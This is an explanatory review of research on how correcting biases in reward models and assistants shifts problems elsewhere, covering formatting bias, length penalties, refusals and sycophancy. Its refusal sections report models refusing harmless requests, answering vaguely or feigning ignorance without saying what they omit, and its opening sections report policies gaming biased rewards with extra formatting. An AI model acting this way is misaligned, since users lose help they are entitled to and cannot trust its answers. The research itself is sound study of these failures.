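Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, measured the preference for formatting directly. They collected answers from seven language models. For each formatting feature, they took 200 answers that had it and paired each with a copy from which they had removed only that feature. A judge with no preference for formatting should choose the formatted version about half the time.

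| Judge or reward model | Bold | Lists | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% |
| Zephyr-Beta-Mistral-7B | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% |

The percentages count a tie as half a win. GPT-4 Turbo always chose the version with emojis or called a tie. The reward model ArmoRM, which scores several aspects of quality separately, was almost neutral about lists and emojis but chose bold text 98% of the time. FsfairX, another reward model, also strongly favoured bold text but tended to choose versions without emojis. A developer therefore cannot assume that a reward model with one formatting bias has the others.

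Some of this preference is reasonable. A user who asks for five countries may well find a numbered list easier to read. In Chatbot Arena's data, people also favoured longer answers, bold text, lists and exclamation marks. GPT-4 typically favoured these features more strongly than people did, and it also favoured emojis and links, which people did not.

Formatting can outweigh content when a language model judges answers. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, two answers correctly calculate the length of a building's shadow. GPT-4 ranked the more rigorous one higher, then reversed its choice when the other gained bold text. They chose the example to illustrate the effect, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen. *Style Outweighs Substance* compared the judgments of language models with more concrete measures of alignment and found no correlation.

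A reward model can acquire these preferences from very little data. Zhang and colleagues started with about 71,600 preference pairs from UltraFeedback and deleted every sample that contained the formatting they wanted to study. A reward model trained on the rest chose lists 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which only the preferred answer had a list. When these made up 0.14% of the data, at most about a hundred pairs, the model chose lists 71.5% of the time. At 0.7%, it chose them 77.5% of the time. For bold text, adding 0.7% raised the preference from 57.5% to 88%. The answers in each added pair differed only in format, and the formatted one was always preferred. Ordinary preference data is less consistent, so it would probably teach the habit less efficiently, but it contains many more formatted answers.

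Optimising against a reward model that prefers formatting makes a language model use more of it. With a reward model biased towards bold text and lists, best-of-N sampling from Llama-3-8B-Instruct raised the share of answers with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9% as N grew, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. DPO also increased both, even when it used the reward model trained after all examples with bold text or lists had been deleted from its data.

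The effect was larger when the researchers trained a model repeatedly on its own new answers. They started from a version of Llama-3-8B that used bold text in 0.4% of its answers and lists in 27%. One round of DPO raised these rates to 4.2% and 45%. Three rounds, with the same total number of reward-model queries, raised them to 27% and 56%.

Over those three rounds, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10% to 33%. Some of the improvement was probably real, since accuracy on school mathematics also rose, from 76.9% to 80.5%. But GPT-4, which judges AlpacaEval, favours bold text, and the length adjustment doesn't correct for that, so some of the 33% may come from formatting.

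### Whether length fixes increased formatting

Those experiments show that formatting bias exists alongside length bias and that training amplifies formatting bias. None of them compared training with and without a length correction, so they can't determine whether penalising long answers makes formatting bias stronger.

The same paper includes a closer example, OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX that its developers trained further on data meant to remove several biases, including length. Its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%, too large a change to attribute to sampling error with 200 pairs, while its preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%. Reducing other biases may have strengthened the preference for lists, but length was only one target of the new data, and there was no control model given the same amount of further training on ordinary data. The preference for lists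 may have risen simply because the preferred responses in the new data contained lists.

Zhang and colleagues also tested their own correction, in which a reward model learns separate scores for quality and format, and training then uses only the quality score. Correcting for bold text and lists together lowered the preference for bold text from 89% to 50.5% and the preference for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little change in accuracy on most kinds of prompt. When they corrected for only one feature, they did not report the preference for the other, so these results do not show whether removing a preference for bold text strengthens a preference for lists.

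The most useful measurements come from *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026), whose main subject is a way to suppress bias by changing individual neurons in a reward model. The paper uses two length corrections as baselines and counts formatting in the trained policies' answers. One correction subtracts a thousandth of a point per character. The other uses locally weighted regression to estimate how much of each score is due to length, then subtracts that amount.

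Two reward models, GRM and FsfairX, labeled pairs of answers with and without each correction, and Gemma-2-9b-it was then trained on the labels with DPO. The uncorrected runs are therefore a proper control. The table gives averages over the trained models' answers to MT-Bench, a chat benchmark. The density column is the average number of bold markers divided by the average length.

| Reward used for labelling | Length (characters) | Bold markers | Bold markers per 1,000 characters | Exclamation marks |
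|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 1,323 | 14.8 | 11.2 | 0.42 |
| GRM | 1,538 | 21.2 | 13.8 | 0.50 |
| GRM, length penalty | 1,194 | 18.3 | 15.3 | 0.66 |
| GRM, length regression | 1,446 | 20.0 | 13.8 | 0.62 |
| FsfairX | 1,612 | 18.6 | 11.6 | 0.24 |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 1,346 | 15.3 | 11.3 | 0.24 |
| FsfairX, length regression | 1,289 | 14.2 | 11.0 | 0.20 |

The number of bold markers fell in all four comparisons. The length penalty may explain this, because longer answers have more phrases to bold, so discouraging length would also discourage bolding.

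However, the popular claim is about dense formatting, and only one of the four cases supports it. With GRM and the length penalty, answers shrank proportionally more than their bold text, so the density of bold text rose by about 11%. It barely changed with GRM and the regression, and it fell slightly in both FsfairX cases. Exclamation marks also became more common with GRM under both corrections. Shinoda and colleagues describe this as bias amplification, but the averages are below one per answer and have no error bars, so a few replies with many exclamation marks could account for the rise.

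Under the length penalty, the share of GRM's pairs in which the preferred answer had more exclamation marks fell from 68% to 59%, excluding ties. The policy trained on those labels nevertheless used more exclamation marks. If the increase is real, a developer who audited only the preference data would have expected a decrease.

Whether the corrections improved the answers depends on the measure. Shinoda and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for a total of eight comparisons. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose in all eight, while the raw win rate fell in seven and the MT-Bench score fell in six. The two win rates diverged most for Llama with GRM and the length penalty, where the controlled rate rose from 37.5% to 44.5% and the raw rate fell from 47.5% to 40.2%. Both rates come from the same answers and the same judge. A developer who believes that the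 judge overrates length should trust the controlled rate, but that rate would also fail to penalize a model for leaving out useful material.

The claim that length control shifted reward to dense formatting is therefore unproven, and the best available counts are mostly evidence against it. These counts cover bold text, paragraphs and exclamation marks in one policy, but not lists or headings. Settling the question would require a similar experiment with lists, more policies and several training seeds.

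### Reward models that mark down long right answers

Developers had good reason to control for length. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, scored 4,000 answers with an ordinary reward model and found that the score rose strongly with length. They trained a small second model alongside the main one to capture the preference for length, then discarded the small model before training the policy. Developers of more recent reward models have instead curated the preference data so that answers don't win merely for being longer.

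Fein and colleagues tested whether this had worked, using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each problem 100 times, then chose one right solution (171 words on average) and one wrong solution (184 words on average). The same model then expanded the right solutions to an average of 477 words by adding explanation and context, while keeping the final answers the same. An unbiased reward model should rank the right solution above the wrong one equally often whether the right one is short or long.

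| Reward model | Short right answer beats wrong one | Long right answer beats wrong one | Long right answer, after removing the verbosity direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, had the familiar bias toward longer answers. It could not tell right solutions from wrong ones when they were of similar length, but it chose the right one 84% of the time when that one was also much longer. The four newer models were much better at the mathematics and favored shorter answers. The AllenAI model's accuracy fell by 25 points when the right solution was long, to only slightly above chance.

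All four newer models still chose long right answers over short wrong ones more often than not, although the result is sometimes described as a preference for the short wrong ones. How often they made the mistake did change, rising from 19% of comparisons to 44% for AllenAI's model. That is a serious fault in a training signal for mathematics, where a correct solution should score higher than an incorrect one, however long it is.

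Fein and colleagues plausibly attribute the reversal to the curated data, but DeBERTa also differs from the newer models in size, architecture and the rest of its training. A clean test would be to train the same reward model once on curated data and once on uncurated data. The long solutions were also rewrites by a fairly small language model, and some of the added text may have been confusing or wrong even though the final answer stayed the same.

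All of the newer models still tended to give longer answers higher scores on RewardBench 2, a collection of answers to more varied prompts. The rank correlation between score and length was 0.27 for Skywork-Llama-8B and 0.37 for AllenAI's model, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. Longer answers in that collection may be better on average, so a positive correlation is not necessarily a bias, but it does show that one test of length bias cannot replace another. The GRPO length experiment used Skywork-Llama-8B as its reward model and added a per-token penalty, even though the model already undervalued long correct answers, at least on school mathematics.

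The reversed bias is overcorrection rather than relocation because it still concerns length. The reward model previously gave too much credit for extra words and now gives too little, with no sign that it has started to favor confidence, flattery or any other off-target feature instead. However, the outcome categories of Lamparth and colleagues apply to trained policies, and this experiment only scored fixed answers. It therefore shows that the reward model was overcorrected, but not whether that would produce a worse policy.

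The last column of the table supports this diagnosis. Fein and colleagues compared the reward models' internal activations on long and short versions of the same right solutions, took the average difference as a direction for verbosity, and removed it. AllenAI's model recovered 19 of the 25 points it had lost, with no loss on short answers. If an unrelated feature had caused the errors, removing this direction should have helped much less. However, the direction might also capture other changes made in the rewriting, such as a more explanatory tone. The recovery in Skywork-Llama-8B was also too small to be statistically significant. In DeBERTa, the same procedure closed the gap by lowering accuracy on long answers to about chance, which confirms that its 84% came from length, not mathematics.

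According to Fein and colleagues' summary, *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) observed that existing methods for removing length bias often overcorrect and lead to poor results in later training. Fein and colleagues also report that Hu, Song and colleagues (2025) divide the appeal of a long answer into its desirability and the amount of information it contains, a distinction that may help explain why this happens. A per-word penalty applies equally to a repeated sentence and a necessary step of a proof, so a model that avoids the penalty may drop either.

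Shinoda and colleagues' results also show that the same correction can work well for one reward model and overcorrect another. They used RM-Bench, which includes easy comparisons, where the better answer has the more elaborate style, and hard ones, where the worse answer does. The length regression took GRM from 87% on the easy comparisons and 46% on the hard ones to 70% and 67%, which nearly removed its style bias. The same method took FsfairX from 88% and 50% to 60% and 80%, so its bias towards elaborate answers became a bias towards plain ones, about half as large. Its overall accuracy stayed at 71%, so that figure alone would not have shown the change.

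## Fewer refusals and more partial answers

Refusals may be a side effect of penalising length, but developers also penalise them directly. A model that has learned to decline dangerous requests often declines harmless ones too, such as a request to explain how to kill a Python process. When developers train it to refuse less, it may answer more questions in full, but it may also give vague or incomplete answers. Developers who only count refusals will record those answers as compliance.

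### Evasive answers in early harmlessness training

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic's models gave evasive answers. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model and chose between two replies at each turn. They chose the more helpful reply when the conversation was about an ordinary task, and the more harmful one when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour. Training then taught the model to avoid the harmful replies. Because these comparisons showed very little about what a good reply to a harmful request looks like, the model could easily learn a stock sentence like "I can't answer that" but had difficulty learning anything better.

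Many of the early policies gave the same exaggerated replies to any remotely sensitive message, for example recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. To find the cause, the researchers scored a policy throughout training, separately for provocative prompts and requests for help. Its harmlessness scores reached the upper tail of those in the human comparison data, while its helpfulness scores stayed in the ordinary range. They concluded that training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. The scores came from the reward model used in training, so they showed which goal training had overdone but not how often the policy evaded a question.

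In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to train a model that would decline harmful requests but explain why. They traced the evasiveness to their crowdworkers, who had rewarded it, and replaced the human judgements of harm with a model's. First, a model criticises and rewrites its own harmful replies according to a short list of principles. A model then chooses which of two replies better follows a principle, and a reward model is trained on these choices and on human judgements of helpfulness.

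Crowdworkers compared the resulting models in live conversations, and the researchers converted their choices into Elo scores, where only the differences between scores matter. The new models were significantly more harmless than the ones trained on human judgements of harm, and not much less helpful. But the researchers had also started telling crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, which probably lowered the older models' harmlessness scores. The new models' lead therefore reflects both safer content and less evasion. Bai and colleagues give sample replies and describe the new model as "virtually never evasive", but they don't report how often it was evasive.

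With too much training, the models became overly harsh or added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to provocative prompts. It looks as if stock reassurance replaced stock refusals, but Bai and colleagues give only examples and do not compare how often the reassurance appeared in the older models. Those models already recommended therapy at the slightest sign of unhappiness, so the reassurance may not have been new. Rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory replies seemed to help, judging by samples.

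### Why a refusal rate is not enough

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) introduced *XSTest*, a test with 250 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones and 200 unsafe questions. They labeled each response as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. Full compliance is any direct attempt to answer. In a full refusal, the model declines, even if it offers an alternative. A partial refusal mixes the two, as when a model warns that killing time at an airport is unsafe and then suggests ways to pass the time.

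In an invented example, developers put 100 harmless questions to a model, then retrain it in two different ways and ask again.

| Reply | Before | Retrained model A | Retrained model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full refusal | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Partial refusal | 10 | 28 | 12 |
| Full compliance | 50 | 52 | 68 |

If partial refusals count as compliance, both retrained models refuse half as often as before and comply with 80 questions, up from 60. But model A gives only two more full answers than before, while model B gives 18 more. Counting partial refusals as refusals would show this difference, but it would hide any improvement from flat refusals to useful partial answers.

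Something similar happened in a small part of Röttger and colleagues' data. They tested Llama 2 with and without its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation. Removing the prompt reduced full refusals of harmless questions from 38% to 14% and partial refusals from 21.6% to 15.6%, so full answers rose from 40% to 70%. But on 25 questions about nonsensical discrimination against real groups, full refusals fell from four to one, partial refusals rose from six to eight, and full answers rose only from 15 to 16. The counts are small and nobody retrained the model, so this example illustrates how the labels work, but it isn't evidence of what refusal training does.

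Researchers who use XSTest disagree on how to count partial refusals. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) counts only full refusals. By that rule, Llama 2's refusal rate would fall from 38% to 14%. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) counts both full and partial refusals, so the rate would fall from 60% to 30%. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) counts partial refusals as errors on XSTest but safe partial answers as successes on *FalseReject* (2025), a newer collection of harmless requests that models tend to refuse.

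Two-label graders also differ in what they count as a refusal. The grading instructions in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) count a polite explanation that redirects the user as a refusal. One grader in *Jagged Judges* (2026) counts partial fulfilment as compliance, although the paper also has a five-level scale with a separate level for it. One paper may therefore report a lower refusal rate than another only because it counts refusals differently.

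The three XSTest labels also miss partial compliance, in which a model withholds part of an answer without saying so. Any direct attempt to answer counts as full compliance, however accurate or relevant it is, so a model that leaves out the most important part still gets the best label. The labels identify a partial answer only if it includes a visible refusal.

*Blind Refusal* (2026) fills this gap by having its grader judge whether the user could do what they asked about after reading the reply. If not, the grader separates flat refusals from replies that deflect with substantial but unhelpful content. *Refusal Steering* (2025) lists feigned ignorance, in which a model claims not to know well-documented facts. This form is even harder to detect, because a grader would have to know what the model can normally answer to distinguish it from a real gap in the model's knowledge.

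### OpenAI's safe completions

In August 2025 OpenAI described a change in how it trains models to handle risky requests. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that refusal training makes a model's response depend too much on the user's apparent intent. They gave o3, an OpenAI reasoning model trained to refuse, two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks. It fully answered the one that read like a physics exercise and flatly refused the one with slightly more suspicious wording.

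Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. The model first learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses this reward:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

Here s is a safety score from 0 (a severe violation of OpenAI's content policy) to 1 (full compliance), and h is a helpfulness score from 0 to 1. An answer can get a high h directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and offering relevant alternatives. Because the two scores are multiplied, a severe violation gets zero even if it is helpful, and a safe but useless refusal scores very low.

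Suppose a full answer to a risky question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, while a general answer scores 0.7 and 1. Their rewards are 0.2 and 0.7, so training favours the general answer, as OpenAI intends. Now suppose the question is harmless, but the safety grader mistakenly gives the full answer only 0.6. The general answer still earns the higher reward, 0.7 compared with 0.6. An overly cautious grader could therefore teach a model to give incomplete answers to harmless questions. The same mistake in refusal training would tend to produce refusals, which are easier to count than incomplete answers.

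To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models with the same architecture and amount of safety training, one to give safe completions and the other, as a control, to refuse. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI trained with safe completions, though these two differ in many other ways. In the main test, each model answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users four times each. A language model graded the answers for safety, then rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

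In the controlled pair, safe completions improved safety on dual-use prompts, which could serve good or bad ends, and left it about the same on harmless and malicious ones. Helpfulness rose slightly on harmless and dual-use prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones, mainly because suggestions and safety advice replaced flat refusals. GPT-5 was also 9 percentage points safer than o3 on dual-use prompts and 10 percentage points safer on malicious ones.

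Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour:

| Reviewers' judgement | Refusal-trained control | Safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| More helpful of the pair | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The remaining failures were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The controlled pair differed in the same direction, so the new training probably accounts for at least part of the gap.

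By these measures, quality rose when OpenAI stopped rewarding flat refusals. It is less clear how much of the gain came from full answers, because a helpfulness score of 3 covers both partial answers and useful alternatives. A model also averages 3 whether it answers every harmless question partially or fully answers half of them (4 points each) and gives only safety advice on the rest (2 points each). The small gain on harmless prompts suggests that partial answers did not replace full ones on a large scale, but they could have replaced some while refusals to other prompts became full answers.

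### When a partial answer hides a refusal

A partial answer to a dual-use question may be what the developers want. If some of the information is dangerous, the model should leave it out, and a general explanation helps an honest user more than a flat refusal. In that case the model has improved, and it would be a mistake to count its partial answers as refusals in another form. Alternatively, the model may still be refusing the part of the question that matters, and the developers' metric no longer counts this as a refusal.

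Which reading is right depends first on whether there was a good reason to leave anything out, and on a harmless question there usually isn't. When there is a reason, the main thing to check is whether the answer states what was omitted. A user who knows that something is missing can look elsewhere or explain why they need it. Without that warning, they may assume the answer is complete and act on it. Developers can also count stated omissions much more easily.

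GPT-5's answer to the fireworks question passes this test. It states that it will not provide currents, battery types, lead lengths or misfire calculations, then suggests safety standards and manufacturers' data. Under XSTest, it would count as a full refusal because it declines the request and offers only alternatives. But the reward does not guarantee such openness. A clear explanation counts towards indirect helpfulness, but a general answer can score well on direct helpfulness without mentioning what it omits. Yuan and colleagues measured safety and helpfulness, but not how often answers mentioned what they left out. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes the more cautious approach of keeping the refusal and adding explanations and safe alternatives.

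Users may prefer answers that hide the omission. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, define partial compliance as a reply that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete and never states a refusal. They gave 480 people a harmless or malicious motive for asking a question, showed them a prewritten reply and collected 3,840 sets of ratings. People liked full answers best, whatever their assigned motive. Partial compliance came second, and it lowered positive ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

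This is good evidence about first impressions. The participants rated each reply immediately and did not have to use it, so they had little chance to discover what was missing. A person who tried to follow a vague answer and failed might have preferred a plain refusal. Such ratings would reward a model for hiding its refusals, whether or not its answers were useful.

Most of the training signals that Zheng and colleagues tested would not have pushed models toward partial answers, though. Five reward models and GPT-4o scored the different kinds of reply, and they often ranked partial compliance last among the refusals. The nine language models in the study also used partial compliance less than other kinds of refusal. The safe-completion reward, unlike those reward models, can score a general answer highly. All nine language models predate GPT-5, so their behavior is a poor guide to that of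 models trained with safe completions.

### Partial answers in newer models

Newer studies have found several kinds of reply between refusing and answering. *DeflectBench* (2026) asked four models to write rhetorical fallacies. Claude substantially undercut about a quarter of its outputs with disclaimers, and 75.5% under one framing of the request. The two models with the highest refusal rates wrote a fallacy other than the one requested in about half of the cases where they complied. Readers can see a disclaimer but may not notice a substituted fallacy. The substitutions could also be ordinary mistakes, and counting outputs cannot rule that out.

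*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports that when models took no position on a person's unpopular opinion, they often avoided the post's main claim and discussed its least contested part instead. The researchers identified this pattern by reading a sample, so its frequency is uncertain.

*Knowing What Not to Answer* (2026) comes closest to testing the skill that safe completions require. It tests models that can read images on compound questions, which have an answerable part and an invalid part. To pass, a model must answer the first and decline only the second. GPT-5's overall accuracy on three sets of results was 55%, 56% and 72% for single questions, but 42%, 43% and 60% for compound ones. These scores don't separate failures where the model said too much from those where it said too little.

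Refusal rates for current models also depend heavily on the test. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of XSTest prompts, but between 15.2% and 45.2% of FalseReject prompts. Refusal rates on XSTest are already so low that developers who measure only full refusals there would learn very little about the effect of a fix.

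Some apparent refusals come from a separate filter rather than the model. On the hard version of OR-Bench, another test of unnecessary refusals, a filter blocked 17.4% of prompts to Claude Opus 5 and the model itself refused a further 6.2%, so the filter accounted for about three quarters of the apparent refusals. Retraining the model would not remove these blocks, but loosening the filter would lower the refusal rate without changing the model's behavior.

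None of these studies counts silent omissions in the same model before and after training to reduce refusals. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) compares models trained with and without markers that control refusals, and reports both partial and full refusals on XSTest. Markers for separate categories of refusal lowered the refusal rate on harmless questions by over 5%. But GPT-4, which graded the replies, marked some refusals as compliant because they gave a reason unrelated to safety. Some of the measured change may therefore be a change in the reasons models gave for refusing.

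The best evidence against relocation comes from *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), which compares three ways of training Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse less. GPT-5.1 graded answers to the same 200 prompts. An answer counted as useful if it did not refuse unnecessarily and scored at least 4 out of 5 for both helpfulness and correctness.

| Training method | Unnecessary refusals | Useful answers | Neither |
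|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 19.5% | 68.5% | 12.0% |
| ACTOR | 14.5% | 72.5% | 13.0% |
| GOAL | 9.0% | 78.5% | 12.5% |

The last column hardly changed as refusals fell, and almost every refusal avoided was matched by an extra useful answer. If refusals had turned into weak partial answers, that column should have grown. Completeness was scored separately and averaged 3.76, 3.84 and 4.18 over all replies. Assuming every refusal received the minimum score of 1, the other answers averaged about 4.4, 4.3 and 4.5, so they were about equally complete under all three methods.

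This comparison is between training methods, not between a model before and after training, and Llama 2 dates from 2023. But the comparison does show that refusals can fall by more than half without an increase in poor answers. A grader could still miss an omission in a fluent answer, particularly on a subject where it can't determine what a complete answer should contain.

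## Reducing sycophancy: lost agreement, other forms of flattery and changes of tone

Sycophancy is agreeing with users too much or flattering them, often at the expense of accuracy. It is harder to penalise than padding because users are often right, and a good assistant should agree with them when they are. A model that learns to agree less may start to contradict people who are right, keep flattering users in ways its developers don't measure, or become so cold that users complain about its tone.

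### Agreement with right and wrong users

Fein and colleagues tested the five reward models from their length experiment for sycophancy. They took questions from four benchmarks and added a sentence in which the user suggested a right or wrong answer. For the baseline rates, they kept only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without a suggestion, so following a wrong suggestion would be unjustified.

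| Reward model | Sides with a wrong user | Sides with a right user |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |

An ideal reward model would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. AllenAI's model nearly always agreed with users who were right, but it also agreed with users who were wrong more than half the time. In 40% of the cases where DeBERTa had picked the right answer unaided, it dropped that answer after the user endorsed it. Sycophancy can't explain that, so the extra sentence probably also confused the model.

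The researchers then tried the method that had worked for verbosity, removing the direction that separated answers matching the user's suggestion from those that didn't. The next table gives simple averages over the four benchmarks. Its last two columns cover questions that the reward model got wrong on its own, where a correct suggestion from the user could have helped.

| Reward model | Sides with a wrong user, before | After | Accepts a right user's help, before | After |
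|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67% | 64% | 44% | 29% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 46% | 35% | 47% | 26% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 26% | 18% | 44% | 26% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 52% | 50% | 82% | 28% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29% | 24% | 39% | 27% |

On average, agreement with users who were wrong fell by 6 points, and acceptance of help from users who were right fell by 24. Most of the questions had four options, so the rates in the last column are close to random guessing.

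Some of this loss is hard to avoid, because a reward model can't distinguish correct users from incorrect ones when it can't determine the answer itself. Suppose a question has two possible answers, users are right 70% of the time, and the reward model's evidence, apart from the user's opinion, makes one answer 90% likely. If the user picks the other answer, the model should multiply its odds of 9 to 1 by the user's odds of 3 to 7. The result is about 3.9 to 1, so it should still favor its original answer. If its evidence had made that answer only 60% likely, the result would be about 0.6 to 1, and it should favor the user's answer.

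A good judge therefore gives the user's opinion some weight, but not too much, especially when the judge has strong evidence of its own. Removing the agreement direction completely is like setting that weight to zero for every question. Fein and colleagues used full strength in this test, although they had tried weaker settings for confidence labels, where half strength improved the calibration of AllenAI's model and full strength made it worse. A partial correction for agreement might also have done less harm.

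Fein and colleagues also checked whether the reward models represented agreement with a wrong user differently from agreement with a right one. For each model, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two from the activations alone. Its AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.84 to 1.00 for separating long answers from short ones. The researchers conclude that a linear correction cannot separately remove the harmful agreement with wrong users, because the two kinds of agreement share a direction.

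This explanation doesn't account for all the results. If the removed direction were the main reason the models sided with wrong users, that habit should have dropped sharply along with the useful agreement, but it hardly changed in two of the five models. On school mathematics, after the correction, AllenAI's model accepted a right user's help in 28% of cases, down from 96%, but sided with wrong users in 89%, up from 76%. The method may have found a poor direction. The experiment is good evidence against this particular fix, but a better one might still separate the two kinds of agreement.

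No unwanted feature took the target's place here, so this is overcorrection with a disappointing effect on the target. The evidence again comes only from reward models scoring fixed answers.

### Models that find fault too often

Language models can make the same mistake when someone asks them for criticism. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 4,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The top comment blamed the poster in half of the posts and cleared them in the rest. Each model gave a one-word verdict on each post. The researchers then tried six ways of reducing sycophancy, including fine-tuning. Adding a sentence to the prompt that asked for direct advice, even if it was critical, worked best.

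| Model | Wrongly clears the poster, before → after | Wrongly blames the poster, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 65% → 28% | 21% → 61% | 57% → 56% |
| Mistral-24B | 56% → 28% | 13% → 37% | 65% → 67% |
| Mistral-7B | 37% → 17% | 44% → 66% | 60% → 57% |
| GPT-4o | 52% → 41% | 5% → 10% | 72% → 75% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 34% → 8% | 38% → 77% | 64% → 57% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44% → 32% | 14% → 22% | 71% → 73% |

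In all six models, wrongful approval fell and wrongful blame rose. The request nearly eliminated wrongful approval in Llama-4-Scout, but the model now blamed 77% of the people whom Reddit had cleared, and its judgement became worse overall. The request helped GPT-4o overall, raising its accuracy by 3 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash are missing from the table because none of the methods improved on their original results.

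Cheng and colleagues chose the best method by F1, which combines the share of at-fault posters that a model blames with the share of blamed posters who are at fault. F1 doesn't count cases where the model correctly clears someone. On this balanced set, a model that blamed everybody would score 0.67, above the average of 0.61 for the eight unmodified models. Llama-4-Scout's F1 rose from 0.65 to 0.68 while its accuracy fell by 7 points, so a developer who relied on F1 would have counted this as a successful fix.

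Although the experiment changed a prompt rather than a reward, and Reddit's verdicts are a rough standard, it is the clearest evidence here that pushing a model away from approval can make it withhold approval that people deserve. Most tests of sycophancy would miss this. According to *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), most studies report a single flip rate, how often a model changes its answer when a user disagrees. A model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score.

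*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) notes that a scale on which zero is the best possible score can show that a model has become less sycophantic, but not that it has passed zero and now leans against the user. The paper also cites a study by Braun that reworded classification questions so that the model had to agree or disagree. That study found a bias towards "no" rather than the expected bias towards agreement. It doesn't show that anti-sycophancy training caused the bias, but it does show that models can err towards disagreement.

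Some newer tests check for both too much agreement and too little. *SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) tests whether a model resists misleading pressure and separately whether it accepts genuine corrections. Assistants varied substantially on both, and those willing to update their answers did not always do so selectively. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) has users state different positions on the same issue and records whether the model agrees with each. The model is too agreeable if it endorses opposite claims and may be too contrary if it rejects both. Developers could run either test on the same questions before and after a fix to check whether it removed only the unwarranted agreement.

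### Flattery without false agreement

A model can flatter someone without endorsing any false statement. Cheng and colleagues use a wider definition, social sycophancy, in which a model protects a person's face too much. Face is a sociological term for the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. The model may offer comfort without criticism, approve of bad behaviour, hedge its advice, suggest only ways of coping, or accept a premise it ought to question.

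In one example, someone who had fallen badly several times while longboarding and had nearly been hit by a car asked how to become more fearless. A person replied that the fear was normal and useful. GPT-4o offered strategies for becoming more fearless. Such a reply can be bad advice even if everything in it is true.

The researchers collected 3,027 open-ended requests for personal advice, each with a human reply, and had GPT-4o label the answers of eight models.

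| Behaviour | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 76% | 22% |
| Indirect language | 87% | 20% |
| Suggesting only ways to cope | 53% | 17% |
| Accepting the user's framing | 90% | 60% |

The results also differed from those of earlier tests of factual sycophancy. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the least socially sycophantic of the eight models, although a previous study had found it the most likely to give in to users' false claims. GPT-4o had the opposite pattern. The two studies used different questions, which may partly explain the reversal, but a developer who has stopped a model from agreeing with false claims can't assume that social flattery has gone too.

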